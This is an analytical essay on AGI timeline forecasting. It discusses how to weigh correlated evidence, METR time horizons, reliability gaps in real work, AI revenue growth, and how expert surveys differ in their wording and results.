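The amount of data LLMs need and their odd errors may both come from poor generalisation, in which case treating them as separate evidence would move a forecast too far. Suppose each is twice as probable if AGI is far off as if it is near, and a forecaster starts with a 30% chance of near-term AGI. Multiplying the two ratios takes the odds against it from 7:3 to 28:3, and the forecast falls to about 10%. But if the two share a cause, the second is hardly a surprise once the forecaster has allowed for the first, and its ratio should be close to 1. If it is exactly 1, the forecast falls only to about 18%.

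Long lists of obstacles, such as Bouchard's six unsolved research problems, raise the same difficulty. Bouchard does not calculate a probability from them, but suppose each has a 30% chance of a solution by 2032. If the six are independent, the chance of solving all of them is:

0.3^6 ≈ 0.07%

That is below Bouchard's limit of 0.1%. But a better way to learn might solve several at once. If solving one gives each of the others in turn an 80% chance, the result is:

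0.3 × 0.8^5 ≈ 10%

A list of steps can also include one that AI does not need. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps. It gives a 40% probability to one of them, the invention of reinforcement learning methods that, unlike human learning, do not work through experience in sequence. A reader objected that people learn most physical skills from scratch in ten years, so an AI that learned the same way could do so before 2043. If so, the step is unnecessary, and removing it multiplies the final probability by 2.5.

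Another error is to count the failures researchers found by searching but not the successes they passed over. Suppose they try 1,000 variants of a problem. A model that fails 1% of the time will almost certainly fail at least once (the probability is 99.996%), and so will a model that fails 10% of the time. A forecaster can therefore learn almost nothing from one published failure about which model she is looking at, but she could learn a lot from the number of failures per 1,000 attempts. Successes can mislead her in the same way, because a company that announces a new theorem seldom says how many other problems its model failed to solve.

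Forecasters can also leave an old failure in the balance after it has gone. Take again a test that models fail in 60% of worlds where AGI is near and 90% where it is not. The failure lowers the forecast from 30% to 22%. Two years later, new models pass. If developers fix such a failure that quickly 80% of the time when AGI is near and 40% of the time when it is not, the whole history has these probabilities:

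0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 if AGI is near

0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 if it is not

The forecast should now be 36%, higher than before anyone ran the test. A forecaster who remembers only the failure is still at 22%.

Patel partly defends sceptics who move on to a new test when models pass the old one. He says that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 model in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It could not, so he concluded that work requires more than he had realised. That is reasonable, but if passing a test is weak evidence that a system can do a job, then models' earlier failures on the test were weak evidence too.

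### Has progress stalled since late 2024?

When Ilya Sutskever said in December 2024 that the field had reached "peak data", it was reasonable to expect progress to slow over the next two years. The main measures show no slowdown, but this is a weaker test than the stall in the example because developers have not yet used all the text.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. In an August 2026 update, AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the leading score at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year.

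Another measure is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of the software tasks a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that two of the project's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, had lowered their estimates of how long the horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. New models had kept up with the fast growth that began in 2024, and METR's revised test showed a faster trend than the old one.

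These two measures are not independent. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a rule of thumb that the time horizon at 80% reliability doubles with every five ECI points. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, which matches the trend in METR's own tests. A forecaster who counts the two measures as separate confirmations repeats the error of multiplying related evidence as if it were independent.

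METR is also running out of tasks that are long enough, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Estimates below 16 hours are rough too. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% reliability, whereas Naam gives 4 hours for the same model. Software also has to be able to score the tasks, which favours tidy problems over the messier ones in most jobs.

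AI has advanced faster in mathematics than many experts expected. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 339 experts. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Inc. Russia reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, that he had prepared with Claude. The first version ran to more than 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets software check each step. Andrew Sutherland of MIT finished independent technical checks a week later, and the proof passed all the main ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, has not yet accepted the proof.

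Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, had argued in March 2025 that pre-training, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software for AI agents would all keep producing gains through 2028. He judges that all four have done so so far, though he too expected slower progress.

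Developers may be short of text even though progress has continued. They may have made up for the shortage with practice on checkable tasks and more computation, which would mean that these substitutes are working. If progress this fast has a probability of 0.8 when AGI is near and 0.5 when it is not, a 30% forecast made in late 2024 should rise to about 41%. A forecaster who chose 30% in late 2026 already knew of this progress, so they should not raise their forecast again because of it.

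### Reliability, real work and revenue

The best evidence for sceptics is about how reliably models can do real work. METR measures a model's time horizon by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. It put Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more for 50% reliability, and at most a fifth of that for 80%. Employers would usually want reliability far above 80%.

Some difference between the two horizons is unavoidable. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, and *h* is its horizon at 50%. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is:

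0.5^(*t*/*h*)

By this formula, the horizon at 80% reliability is about a third of *h*, and the horizon at 99% is about a seventieth. A model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of about 5 hours at 80% and 14 minutes at 99%. Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% was shorter than the formula gives, so it makes mistakes on shorter tasks more often than a constant rate would predict.

The effect of the reliability gap on a forecast depends on how fast the horizons grow. If the 50% and 80% horizons both double every four months, the 80% horizon will reach today's 50% level in nine or ten months. By the formula, the 99% horizon would take about two years to reach that level. A wide reliability gap is therefore a good reason not to let today's models work alone, but it delays AGI by many years only if reliability improves much more slowly than METR's trend.

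Naam argues that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. In September 2026 OpenAI published month-by-month data on how often AI completed its researchers' tasks, and it released a longer series in November. Google DeepMind published a similar chart covering only one period. Naam finds that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on ECI and METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long. From June to October, the length of OpenAI tasks that AI could complete at that rate also grew far more slowly than those estimates predict, so the gap widened.

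Part of the gap arises because METR times its tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer needs, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Correcting for a tenfold difference in speed would still leave a threefold gap at OpenAI. The 16-minute figure is also higher than OpenAI's own because Naam adjusted it for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools.

The slow growth is harder to interpret. Researchers who trust a new model more may give it harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. Four or five months is also a short period. Even so, this is better evidence about whether AI can do the job than a benchmark is, and sceptics can fairly give it more weight than another list of puzzles that models get wrong.

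Anthropic has not published comparable data. METR examined the company's internal records and estimated that its capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thinks help from AI probably explains most of the acceleration by October 2026, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other resources appears to explain much of it. According to Naam, Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence, so outsiders can't settle the question.

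Patel's main evidence is that companies aren't spending trillions of dollars on AI. He argues that they would if it could replace the world's knowledge workers, who earn tens of trillions a year. He rejects the usual explanation that new technology spreads slowly. Skilled immigrants start work in a new country almost immediately, he argues, and an AI with their abilities could read a company's files within minutes and share what it learned with every copy of itself.

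This argument, made in December 2025, is good evidence that the models of that time were far from doing all knowledge work. It is weaker evidence about 2032, because revenue has grown so fast. AI Futures Project reported in April that Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold a year and had reached the range of $10 billion. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion, $10 billion is a three-thousandth of their pay. Revenue would match their pay in about three and a half years if it grew tenfold a year, and in about four and a half if it grew sixfold. Neither rate is likely to last that long, and AI Futures Project itself expects growth to slow. But we would expect low revenue in 2025 whether AGI was a few years away or decades away.

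### What the experts were asked

Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), in which 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question covers all current approaches, not only LLMs, but it doesn't cover new methods or specify a date. Someone who expected AGI in 2029 after one more breakthrough would give the same answer as someone who expected it in 2100. The result therefore supports the claim that scaling is not enough, but it is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

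The 76% may describe far fewer people than the survey's 475 respondents, because they could choose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, for example, and only 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. Of all respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and about 20% were students. The report appeared in March 2025, before most of the progress on ARC-AGI-2 and all of it on ARC-AGI-3.

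Other surveys do ask for dates, with very different results:

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
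| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | Median October 2032 |

The AI Impacts survey shows how much wording affects forecasts. It covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The median forecasts for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and for when they could automate every occupation, are 69 years apart, even though machines capable of the first could presumably also do the second. Quoting only one median can make the same researchers look moderately hopeful or deeply sceptical.

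The Forecasting Research Institute uses a strict definition of AGI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039 if it happens before 2100. Multiplying these gives about 20% by 2039, which is approximate because both figures are medians. The implied chance by 2032 is lower still.

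The same panel may have been too cautious about METR's tests. Its median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% reliability to grow from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, METR announced that Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours, so most of that growth came within weeks. This is a mild reason to move the panel's dates for AGI earlier, but not to discard them, because completing longer software tasks is only part of the panel's definition of AGI.

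Metaculus, a public forecasting site, asks about a system that must also assemble a complicated model car, so its question, unlike the institute's, requires robotics. In October 2022, its forecasters gave a 50% chance that such a system would exist by 2040. That estimate has since moved about eight years earlier.

The shortest forecasts come from people who follow the leading companies closely or run them. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development. METR's finding about Anthropic changed their forecast more than any other single factor. They estimated that AI was already speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given that a chance of under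 4%.

The forecasters wrote the update quickly and warn that it may contain modelling errors. If spending explains more of Anthropic's acceleration than METR thinks, the forecasters' dates are too early. Their forecasts also change a lot. By April, Lifland's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Changes of that size within months suggest that such forecasts are useful for seeing which way the evidence points, but not for choosing between 2028 and 2031.

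Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in December 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away. By October 2026 he expected it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He also acknowledged that he used some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously. His co-founder, Shane Legg, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, Inc. Russia reports. Neither article gives the definition of AGI behind these forecasts, so we can't compare them directly with the institute's.

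80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compared five groups of forecasters and concluded that all had shortened their estimates in recent years, but that none was especially reliable. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in their panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. An average of such forecasts hides both the disagreement and the uncertainty. It is a reasonable starting point for someone without a view of their own, but it should not override direct evidence about whether progress is continuing.

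### How forecasters weigh the limits themselves

Lifland is one of the few forecasters who say how much the data limit changes their dates. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, so it has no separate limit on text. In August he judged that adding one would make his forecast "a bit" later, mainly in cases where developers can't fully rely on synthetic data. That is close to Amodei's view in 2023 that a stall was possible but unlikely.

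Forecasters who take account of the models' weaknesses still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Hassabis lists continual learning, memory and basic mistakes in reasoning as problems that researchers must solve before AGI, but still expects it by 2029. Patel, who also considers continual learning essential, expects AGI to take longer. Because they largely agree about what is missing, another example of a model making a mistake would do little to settle their disagreement about how long it will take to build.
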